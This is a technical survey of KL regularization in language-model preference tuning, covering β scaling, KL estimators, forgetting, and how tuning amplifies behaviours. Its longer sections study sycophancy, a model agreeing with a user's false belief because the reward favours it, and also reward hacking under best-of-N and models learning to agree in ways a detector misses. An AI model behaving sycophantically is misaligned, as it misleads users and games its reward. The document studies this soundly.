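Because β converts nats into units of reward, its meaning changes when a loss counts either one differently. Ordinary DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens of a response. The Olmo developers use a version that divides each response's log-ratio by its length, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes. The loss for a pair is then

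−log σ( β · { log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] / |y_w| − log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] / |y_l| } )

where |y| is the number of tokens. *Olmo 3* uses this loss with β = 5, which looks enormous beside the usual 0.1. But if both answers have 500 tokens, dividing by 500 turns it into an ordinary β of 0.01. For 50-token answers the equivalent is 0.1, and for 10,000-token reasoning traces it is 0.0005. One setting therefore regularizes short answers much more strongly than long ones, when distance means nats over the whole response. If the two answers differ in length, no single ordinary β gives the same loss.

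The scale of β depends on the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searches values from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO, but from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO, which scores each answer by its length-averaged log-probability under the model being trained. SimPO has no reference model, so its β does not penalize divergence from one. A larger β only makes the loss more sensitive to the gap between the two answers' scores.

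Even in ordinary DPO, β combines two quantities. Kruzhilov writes it as the KL coefficient divided by the amount of noise in the labelers' choices. The preference data determine only this ratio, so the same β can correspond to different KL coefficients on a clean dataset and a noisy one.

The reward scale causes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.1 when 1% are. The division doubles the reward differences in the first case and multiplies them by about ten in the second,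 but it doesn't change the KL term. A fixed β is therefore about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt.

### Estimating the penalty in reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues compare two common ways of estimating the penalty from sampled responses. For a sampled token, let ρ be the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. The first estimator, K1, is −log ρ, and the second, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both have the correct average, but K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample, which is why many implementations use it.

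However, training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. A change in the weights affects the average by changing both the estimator's value on each response and how often the model produces that response. Putting the estimator in the reward accounts only for the change in frequency, while putting it directly in the loss accounts only for the change in its value on the responses already sampled.

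For K1, the changes in value average to zero because probabilities must sum to one. K1 therefore gives an unbiased gradient in the reward, but in the loss it applies no penalty on average, at any β, and only adds noise. K3 gives a biased gradient in either place. GRPO puts K3 in the loss, where it behaves like a token-by-token penalty on the divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the tuned model.

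Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses, and tuning has raised its refusal rate from 30% in the reference model to 99%. The gradient of the intended penalty with respect to the log-odds of refusing is then 0.054β. With K3 in the loss, the gradient is 0.69β, about 13 times as large. The two gradients are almost equal when the model is still close to the reference.

The end point also changes. If refusals score 0.5 higher and β = 0.1, the tilted distribution refuses 98% of the time, but training with K3 in the loss and without GRPO's reward rescaling settles at 87%. At β = 0.05, compliance is 0.01% under the tilted distribution and 7% with K3 in the loss. A common implementation of nominally the same objective can therefore preserve a minority behaviour that the tilted distribution nearly eliminates.

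Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%.

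Shah and colleagues also tracked Qwen's distribution during training. Using K3 in the loss kept the divergence from the reference to the tuned model lower, and using K1 in the reward left the outputs less varied. Both findings fit the calculation above, although they say these findings do not directly explain the difference in scores. Weaker regularization generally worked better for this kind of task, and in a separate test on code reasoning the best run had no penalty.

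### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained without the penalty does not necessarily move far from its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO without a KL term to SFT. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each method, they tried many combinations of hyperparameters and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and older abilities. For the language model, the tests of older abilities covered general knowledge, instruction following, coding and, with TruthfulQA, whether the model repeats common falsehoods.

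Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar scores only by losing older abilities, most sharply after training on mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version that they could train to completion. They first trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as an answer for an even image. Many output distributions solve this task perfectly, and some are much closer to the original network's than others. Across both training methods, the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language model experiments, divergence on the new task explained 71% of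 the variation in forgetting.

These figures use the divergence from the original model to the tuned one, the reverse of the direction usually penalized. In the toy task, the usual direction did nearly as well, at 93%.

A correlation like this could arise because both quantities grow during training. But Shenfeld and colleagues also found the perfect labeling of the digits closest to the original network and used SFT to train a network on it. That network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. At least in this toy setting, the distribution the network learns seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

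They trace reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model as it trains. On the chemistry task, GRPO and a simpler method that only reinforces the model's own correct answers both moved the model less than SFT and SimPO, which learned from answers written by other models. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

Their theorem explains the pattern in an idealized case. When the reward is either 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to its starting point among those that always succeed. If the model can represent any distribution, this policy is the starting model conditioned on success, which is also the limit of the tilted distribution as β approaches zero. At β = 0 the objective doesn't distinguish among successful responses, so the training method would determine how probability is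 divided among them.

The proof treats each update as an exact reweighting of the model's outputs, which ordinary gradient steps only approximate. In practice, common correct answers come up more often in training and tend to gain probability faster than rare ones, so the original proportions among correct answers may not last.

This suggests that on-policy training will mostly spare inherited dispositions that have no bearing on the reward. It does not protect a disposition that the reward penalizes, since even the successful policy closest to the starting model must lose it. The evidence comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters and mainly concerns abilities. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of responses, often from other models, so it probably lacks much of this implicit protection.

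### Forward and reverse KL

SFT minimizes the divergence from the training data to the model, known as forward KL. Regularized reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence from the model to the tilted distribution, known as reverse KL. A common intuition is that forward KL should cause less forgetting, because it heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something in the target. The model therefore spreads its probability across everything in the target. Reverse KL lets a model concentrate on one cluster of outputs, or mode, and leave out the rest.

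Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) show with a simulation in *Retaining by Doing* that this depends on the shape of the model's distribution. When the model was a single bell curve that had to move from old behaviour to new, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting, reducing the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.64, against 0.70 for reverse KL. When it had two curves, one already matching the old behaviour, forward KL reduced the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second curve and left the first largely intact. They argue that language models, with their many kinds of behaviour, are more like the second case.

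They then tested the explicit penalty on Llama and Qwen chat models of up to 8 billion parameters, training each on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. The tests for forgetting included two sets of safety prompts. GRPO with β = 0.05 and GRPO with β = 0 had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama on instruction following. So the penalty was not the main reason that reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT. But a β of 0.05 is a weak penalty when the reward is 0 or 1. At the tilted optimum, the odds of a correct answer are exp(20), or about 485 million, times what they are under the reference model. The comparison is therefore little evidence of what a strong penalty would preserve.

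Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyze the two-mode picture mathematically. Let w be the share of probability that the model gives to the old behaviour, and suppose it already represents both behaviours perfectly. If the two never overlap, forward KL on new data alone equals

log [1 / (1 − w)]

This falls steadily as w, the old behaviour's share, decreases, so training drives w to zero. The data contain no examples of the old behaviour, so any probability assigned to it leaves less for the examples they do contain. Mixing in examples of the old behaviour prevents this. If they make up 10% of the data, the best w is 10%.

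For reverse KL, suppose the target gives the old behaviour a share α. The loss is then

w log (w/α) + (1 − w) log [(1 − w)/(1 − α)]

which is lowest at w = α. The old behaviour keeps its share, and when the two behaviours are very different, learning the new one barely disturbs the old one's details.

The result assumes a target that retains the old behaviour. In preference tuning the target is the tilted distribution, so α depends on the reward and β. If the reward favours the new behaviour and β is small, α may be close to zero, and reverse KL will reproduce that. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find the same for one recent training method, which can collapse onto the higher-reward mode when its KL penalty is too weak. Sampling adds another risk. If the old behaviour has a 1% share, a batch of 64 responses has about a 53% chance of containing no examples of it, which leaves that update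 without direct evidence about whether to keep it.

### Current practice

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes the controller that Ziegler's group used to hold the divergence at a chosen target. The controller raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered β when the divergence was below it, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds could then finish at the same distance.

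Developers have since returned to small fixed values of β or removed the penalty. Open Instruct, an open-source training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05. According to Lambert, the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 through K3, all large Chinese models, have no penalty for diverging from a reference model. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

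These runs mostly use verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, which Lambert considers much harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model. Penalties remain common in tuning on human preferences, but if a later stage has no penalty, as in Olmo 3, the β of the earlier stage does not limit the final distance.

With long agent tasks, developers also need to control the mismatch between two copies of the model. Training systems often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy while they update the current one. In TMax, instability grew when tasks ran past ten turns and was absent below five. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, training on outdated samples stayed stable with a reference penalty at β = 0.005 but not without a penalty. Newer recipes instead limit the mismatch, for example by ignoring tokens on which the two copies' probabilities differ too much.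 This limits how far the model moves from its recent versions, but many small moves can still add up to a large distance from the original reference.

### Measuring distance in a sweep

An experiment that varies β should therefore report the KL divergence each model reached. It should also state the direction of the divergence, the prompts, estimator and checkpoint used to measure it, and whether the figure is per token or per response. Researchers should report the optimizer and learning rate too, since in Kruzhilov's sweep these determined whether the model moved at all when β was tiny.

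Suppose a sweep finds the same refusal rate in models trained at β = 0.001 and β = 0.1. If the first model is 50 nats from the reference and the second is 2, the disposition has survived a large change in the model's outputs. If both are 2 nats away, the sweep has tested only one distance. A controller like the one Ziegler's group used would avoid this ambiguity by letting researchers set the distances directly and record the β needed to reach each one.

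## Which behaviours grow, shrink or stay the same

Which dispositions change at the optimum depends on the reward and on the reference model's own responses. A model's distance from the reference does not show which ones have changed. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an exact rule for the change. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's view even when the view is false, but the rule holds for any behaviour one can score from the text of a response.

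### The covariance rule

Take one prompt, and let g(y) be 1 if response y shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g over a model's responses is the probability of the behaviour. In the tilted distribution, each reference response counts in proportion to its weight, exp(r/β), so

E*[g] = E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z

Here E* is an average over the tilted distribution, E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses, and Z is the average weight. Subtracting E_ref[g] from both sides gives the rule:

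E*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if responses that show the behaviour have larger weights, on average, than the others. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the coefficient used here, so their formula has exp(βr).)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on training, so one can calculate the predicted change for any β by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies this kind of reweighting to 8,192 responses per prompt, though to study reward rather than dispositions. A pool of that size cannot represent a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and will usually miss responses much rarer than one in 8,000.

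For a yes-or-no behaviour, let p be its probability under the reference model. Let m₁ be the average weight of the responses that show it and m₀ the average weight of the rest. The rule becomes

change in probability = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The behaviour grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if it is smaller. Its odds change by a factor of m₁/m₀.

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

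p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it) / β

With strong regularization, whether a behaviour grows or shrinks depends only on the two average rewards, and halving β doubles the change. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so light tuning has the most effect on behaviours that the reference model shows about half the time. Shapira and colleagues infer that sycophancy barely grows on questions where the reference model is confident of its answer, which is true for large β but not for small β. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 raises a behaviour from 0.1% of responses to 96%.

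### Four cases

Suppose that the reference model shows some behaviour in 10% of its responses, and that the reward depends only on whether a response shows it. The table gives the behaviour's probability at the optimum, with a last column for a behaviour that the reference model never shows:

| β | Scores 1 higher | Same reward | Scores 1 lower | Absent from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 10% | 9% | 0% |
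| 1 | 23% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 10% | 0.0005% | 0% |

At β = 10, a reward gap of 1 (a 73% preference among labelers) barely changes how often a behaviour occurs, so a habit that most labelers dislike remains almost as common as before. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes a behaviour nearly universal or nearly eliminates it. The approximation for weak tuning is accurate at β = 10, but it gives a frequency of 19% instead of the correct 23% at β = 1, and 28% instead of 45% at β = 0.5.

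A behaviour that doesn't affect the reward keeps its share at every β, and equally good answers keep their relative proportions. Equal average rewards are not enough to keep a behaviour's share constant, because the average weights exp(r/β) must match, and these are higher when rewards vary more. Suppose responses with and without the behaviour have normally distributed rewards with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 for those that show it and 0.5 for the rest. The behaviour then rises from 10% to 14% at β = 1 and to 33% at β = 0.5, because more of the highest-scoring responses show it.

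If the reference model gives a behaviour a probability of exactly zero, no reward can introduce it. In practice, language models give nearly every behaviour a nonzero probability, but a very rare one may stay rare because training seldom samples it.

### How the direction can reverse

The table assumes that every response with the behaviour has the same reward. When rewards vary within each group, a behaviour can grow at one β and shrink at another. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case.

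Suppose the user holds a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it 10% of the time. Agreeing responses always score 1. Most corrections are clumsy and score 0, but one in a hundred is excellent and scores 3. The average correction scores only 0.03, so with strong regularization agreement grows:

| β | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.77 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
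| 0.3 | 1.4% |

Agreement peaks near β = 0.77 and falls below its original 10% once β is below about 0.45. This happens because excellent corrections gain probability much faster than clumsy ones as β falls. Near β = 0.77, the average correction in the tuned model's output scores 1, the same as agreement, and at lower β it scores higher. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, as 1/β increases, a behaviour grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current tilted distribution, not under the reference model.

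The reversal can also favour an unwanted behaviour. If most agreeing responses score badly but a few score very highly, agreement will shrink under strong regularization and grow under weak. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward are an extreme form of this problem. A trial run at a large β can therefore mispredict whether a behaviour will grow or shrink at a small β.

Shapira and colleagues plotted rewards for three randomly chosen prompts and found that those for agreeing and correcting responses were skewed to different degrees, so the conditions for a reversal may well arise in practice. Whether a reversal occurs at a given β depends on the highest-scoring responses, which are hard to measure. If one response in a hundred is excellent, a group of 64 responses will include no excellent ones about half the time.

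### Why a reward might favour agreement

Optimization amplifies a preference for agreement that is already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labelers' choices exactly and there are unlimited comparisons, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the labelers' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing one.

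This is not the same as counting which kind of response wins more often. Suppose that 80% of agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is 0.1 lower than that of a correction, because a few large losses outweigh many small wins. Agreement declines only if β is above about 17, although a developer looking only at average rewards would expect it to decline. At β = 1, it rises from 10% to 17%, because the bad responses have almost disappeared and the ordinary agreeing responses gain more than the bad ones lose.

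Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in real labels. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the labelers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. A single feature changed the probability of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points.

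A low β can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which raises a behaviour's frequency from 10% to 12% at β = 1 and to 55% at β = 0.1. This calculation treats the feature in isolation. Agreeing responses may also be less truthful, and the reward for accuracy would then offset some of the gain.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers might reward agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, labels from the people who wrote the prompts should produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters. The paper does not test this conjecture.

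### Best-of-N as a tilt

Testing the covariance rule directly would require training the same model at many values of β. Best-of-N sampling is a substitute that requires no training. It draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Increasing N increases the optimization pressure.

Best-of-N also reweights the reference distribution. Let U(y) be the share of reference responses that score no higher than y. If no two responses tie, best-of-N multiplies the probability of y by

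N · U(y)^(N−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares this factor with the exponential one, exp(r/β)/Z. The two are equal exactly when the reward is log U(y) and β is 1/(N − 1). With any other reward they differ, but both still increase with the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching covariance rule for best-of-N, with U^(N−1) in place of exp(r/β).

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the divergence from the reference is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. The bound is 0.6 nats for N = 4, 2.5 nats for N = 32 and 7.3 nats for N = 4,096. Even a large N is therefore fairly mild optimization compared with some of the training runs described earlier.

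How closely best-of-N matches the tilted distribution depends on the reward and on N. With bounded rewards and some technical conditions, the two become close as N grows, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). But *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that there is no general guarantee for a fixed N. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) get a closer match by setting N to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If rewards are uniformly distributed, this method's divergence from the reference model is within 0.007 nats of that of a tilted distribution with the same average reward.

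Best-of-N differs mainly in using only the ranking of responses. Suppose again that 10% of responses show a behaviour and that they all score higher than the rest. Best-of-32 selects a response with the behaviour 97% of the time, whether its advantage is 1 or 0.01. In the tilted distribution for β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.01 would raise the behaviour's share only to 11%. Best-of-N can therefore test whether optimizing for reward makes a behaviour more or less common, but it can't show how much change a particular β allows.

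Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true quality of the selected responses can change as N grows: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The probability of a behaviour can change in any of these ways too, for the same reasons that it can reverse direction under the tilt.

### Tests on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with a user who is wrong. They used factual questions in which the user either tentatively suggests an incorrect answer or challenges the model's first answer and asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, half with an instruction to support the user's view and half with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

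Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, a share that was similar for all three reward models regardless of size. On most prompts, corrections had the higher average reward, so the rule for weak tuning predicts that sycophancy should fall there. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the number of prompts on each side, the size of the reward gaps, and how often the reference model already agrees.

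The two instructions probably affected more than agreement. A model told to support the user may also sound warmer or more assured, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, so some of the measured gap may be a reward for style. The covariance rule also requires the responses that the reference model would give without special instructions, and the responses used here differ from those.

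They then used best-of-N to check the direction of change. They divided the prompts by which kind of response had the higher average reward, sampled ordinary responses from a different model, and used the same reward model to select the best of each N. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as predicted.

Part of this result follows from the design, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. The design did not guarantee that reward gaps measured on instructed responses would carry over to another model's ordinary ones, but they did. Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of this second model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned starting point. That comparison involves one trained checkpoint, so it shows a change in the expected direction but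 not how the change depends on β. The study used best-of-N in place of a β sweep throughout.

Results from Sharma and colleagues are a reason for caution about that substitution. They used the preference model that Anthropic had used as a reward model to train Claude 2. Best-of-N with up to 32 samples reduced mimicry, where a model repeats a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet, but mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2.

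This does not contradict the rule, because the starting models differed and the covariances may have differed too. The methods also differ more generally, since best-of-N treats each prompt separately, whereas training changes weights that all prompts share. What a model learns from one kind of prompt can therefore alter its behaviour on another.

### When the training data look neutral

The covariance rule takes the reward for each prompt as given, but a network has to extrapolate from limited preference data. A behaviour that looks neutral in the data may not stay at its reference level on prompts outside the data.

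Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model became more sycophantic after DPO. They gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

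The preference data do not openly reward agreement with the user. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. A language model judge classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to which models wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the large model gave in to challenges 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. The researchers then trained 15 more models on responses from other pairs of models. The log ratio of the two response-writing models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

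Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, reduced the trained model's rate to 0.6%. It also reduced accuracy on the full question set from 56% to 39%. DPO seems to have trained the model to resemble the writer of the preferred responses and differ from the writer of the rejected ones in many ways, including in situations that the pairs didn't cover.

The implicit reward for giving in was positive on the test prompts, even though the data contained almost no comparisons of that behaviour. The rule still holds for this learned reward, but one cannot tell whether the reward is positive or negative by inspecting the labels. Blank and colleagues used the Olmo 3 value of β in their main experiments, so those experiments do not show whether stronger regularization would have prevented the transfer.

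### How much the reference model contributes

If the reference model is already sycophantic, preference tuning may add little. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared successive checkpoints of three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

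One of the three models was Olmo 3, in which Blank and colleagues had seen sycophancy more than double. On the benchmark closest to Blank and colleagues' test, Yang and colleagues found an increase from 60.5% to 63.8%. The higher starting rate alone does not explain the smaller change, because DPO multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.2 in Blank and colleagues' experiment, and the same factor would have raised 60.5% to 83%. Either the learned reward for agreement must differ between the two sets of prompts, or the two tests must count different behaviours.

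The tests differ. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, with written rebuttals that escalated to invented justifications and citations. Even within the experiment by Blank and colleagues, the effect of DPO depended on how the user worded the challenge. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. The large increase appeared only when the user challenged the answer without offering another.

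These results suggest that much of the sycophancy in a preference-tuned model comes from its reference model, and that tuning can raise or lower it depending on the data and the prompts. Some of the reference model's sycophancy may still come from earlier human preference labels because, as Yang and colleagues point out, preference-tuned models wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data.

### A minimal correction to the reward

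Shapira and colleagues propose a way to stop preference tuning from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. Without the penalty, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies them by exp(−λ/β), which cancels that factor exactly and leaves agreement at its reference rate. The relative probabilities among agreeing responses stay as they were in the tilted distribution, as do those among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that do not increase agreement, this one has the smallest KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum.

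The correction preserves whatever sycophancy the reference model has. If the reference model agrees with a false belief 80% of the time, the corrected model will too. Reducing that rate would require a larger penalty or a better reference model.

The right penalty can also change with β. When agreement always scores 1 more than correction, λ is 1 at every β. In the earlier example with rare excellent corrections, λ is 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0.3. A developer who calculated the penalty at β = 1 and then trained at β = 0.5 would push agreement down from the reference rate of 10% to 3%. Because a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps the average rate of agreement steady but allows agreement to rise on some prompts and fall on others.

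Either version needs a detector that catches responses that agree with a false belief, even implicitly. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a related penalty. They trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations to score sycophancy, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They asked a model for feedback on 300 poems and measured how much more positive the feedback was when the user claimed to like the poem than when they claimed to dislike it. Under best-of-N sampling with the UltraRM reward model, this difference grew as N increased with the original reward and shrank with the corrected one.

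Papadatos and Freedman chose the size of their penalty from the spread of the scores rather than from the formula for λ. Neither they nor Shapira and colleagues trained a model on the corrected reward. An end-to-end test would compare two models trained at the same β, one with the minimal correction and one without, on their sycophancy and the quality of their other answers.

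## What happens to variety and minority answers

Coffee and tea are both reasonable answers when a user asks a chatbot to suggest a drink. How a model divides its probability among acceptable answers is also a disposition, and tuning can change it without making any single answer worse. A model that always suggests coffee has lost variety, even though coffee is a good suggestion. If a model concentrates its probability in the same way on contested political questions, it gives only the majority's view.

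### Equal rewards keep the old imbalance

Tuning changes the odds between two answers only when their rewards differ, so it does not correct an imbalance between answers with equal rewards. If the reference model produces "coffee" nine times as often as "tea" and both earn the same reward, the ratio is still nine to one at the optimum, whether β is 10 or 0.001.

The reference model may already have lost some variety during supervised fine-tuning, and a strong penalty during preference tuning cannot restore it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect different kinds of diversity, one measured over next-token predictions and the other over whole outputs.

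Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this problem remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 40% of the time, while the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds of giving A rather than B are 9 × (40/60) = 6, so it gives A 86% of the time even though most raters prefer B.

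The table gives A's share at the optimum for this case and two others, counting only A and B:

| β | Reference 90%, raters 40% | Reference 50%, raters 40% | Reference 90%, raters 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 1.7% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 90% |

The tuned model keeps the reference's bias when β is large, but when β is small it exaggerates the raters' preference until the minority answer almost disappears. In the first column, the tuned model matches the raters at β ≈ 0.16, but other prompts would need other values, and for some prompts no value works. For example, if raters favored A by 60 to 40, the tuned model would give A more than 90% of the time at every β, because the reference and the reward would both favor A.

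Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the reference gives one answer almost no probability and the tuned model effectively never produces it. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference model usually favored one response almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is part of the reason, since a response's probability tends to shrink exponentially with its length.

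That explanation also limits what we can infer about opinions from the measurement. A long response in favor of tea may be far less probable than a short one in favor of coffee, but there are many more ways to write the long one. The probability of recommending tea is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that recommend it. A model can therefore give one text a much higher probability than another and still express the two views about equally often.

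### Matching the raters' spread

Xiao and colleagues asked which penalty would make the tuned model's odds equal the raters' odds. Up to terms that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each response. Averaged over the model's outputs, this bonus is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The best policy is then

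π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

and A gets exactly 40% in the example above. The reference model has disappeared from the formula.

Without the KL penalty, the text can become incoherent. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model has not learned to score them low enough to offset their number. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 with the penalty. They therefore kept the entropy bonus only for responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and used a KL-style penalty for the rest.

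This modified method improved the match in their 2024 experiments. The KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of responses, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the entropy of the Llama outputs also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, so they became less varied by this measure. Their average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. There are more possible long texts than short ones, so a bonus that treats all texts alike may favor length instead of a wider range of views.

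Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model but give it a separate coefficient. The KL penalty does two jobs: it rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and it rewards outputs that the reference finds probable. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, sets the first with α and the second with β. The optimum is

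π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the usual tilted distribution. In the first example, with β = 0.1, A's share is 14% when α is also 0.1. It rises to 45%, close to the raters' 40%, when α is 1. Raising α lowers the weight of both the reward and the reference, so β can be small without exaggerating the majority's preference.

Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with β = 0.1 and several values of α. They compared the results with ordinary DPO sampled at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately and soon produces nonsense. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety on all nine pairs of measures. In an experiment on mathematics, it beat ordinary DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems when each model had 128 attempts. Ordinary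 DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works.

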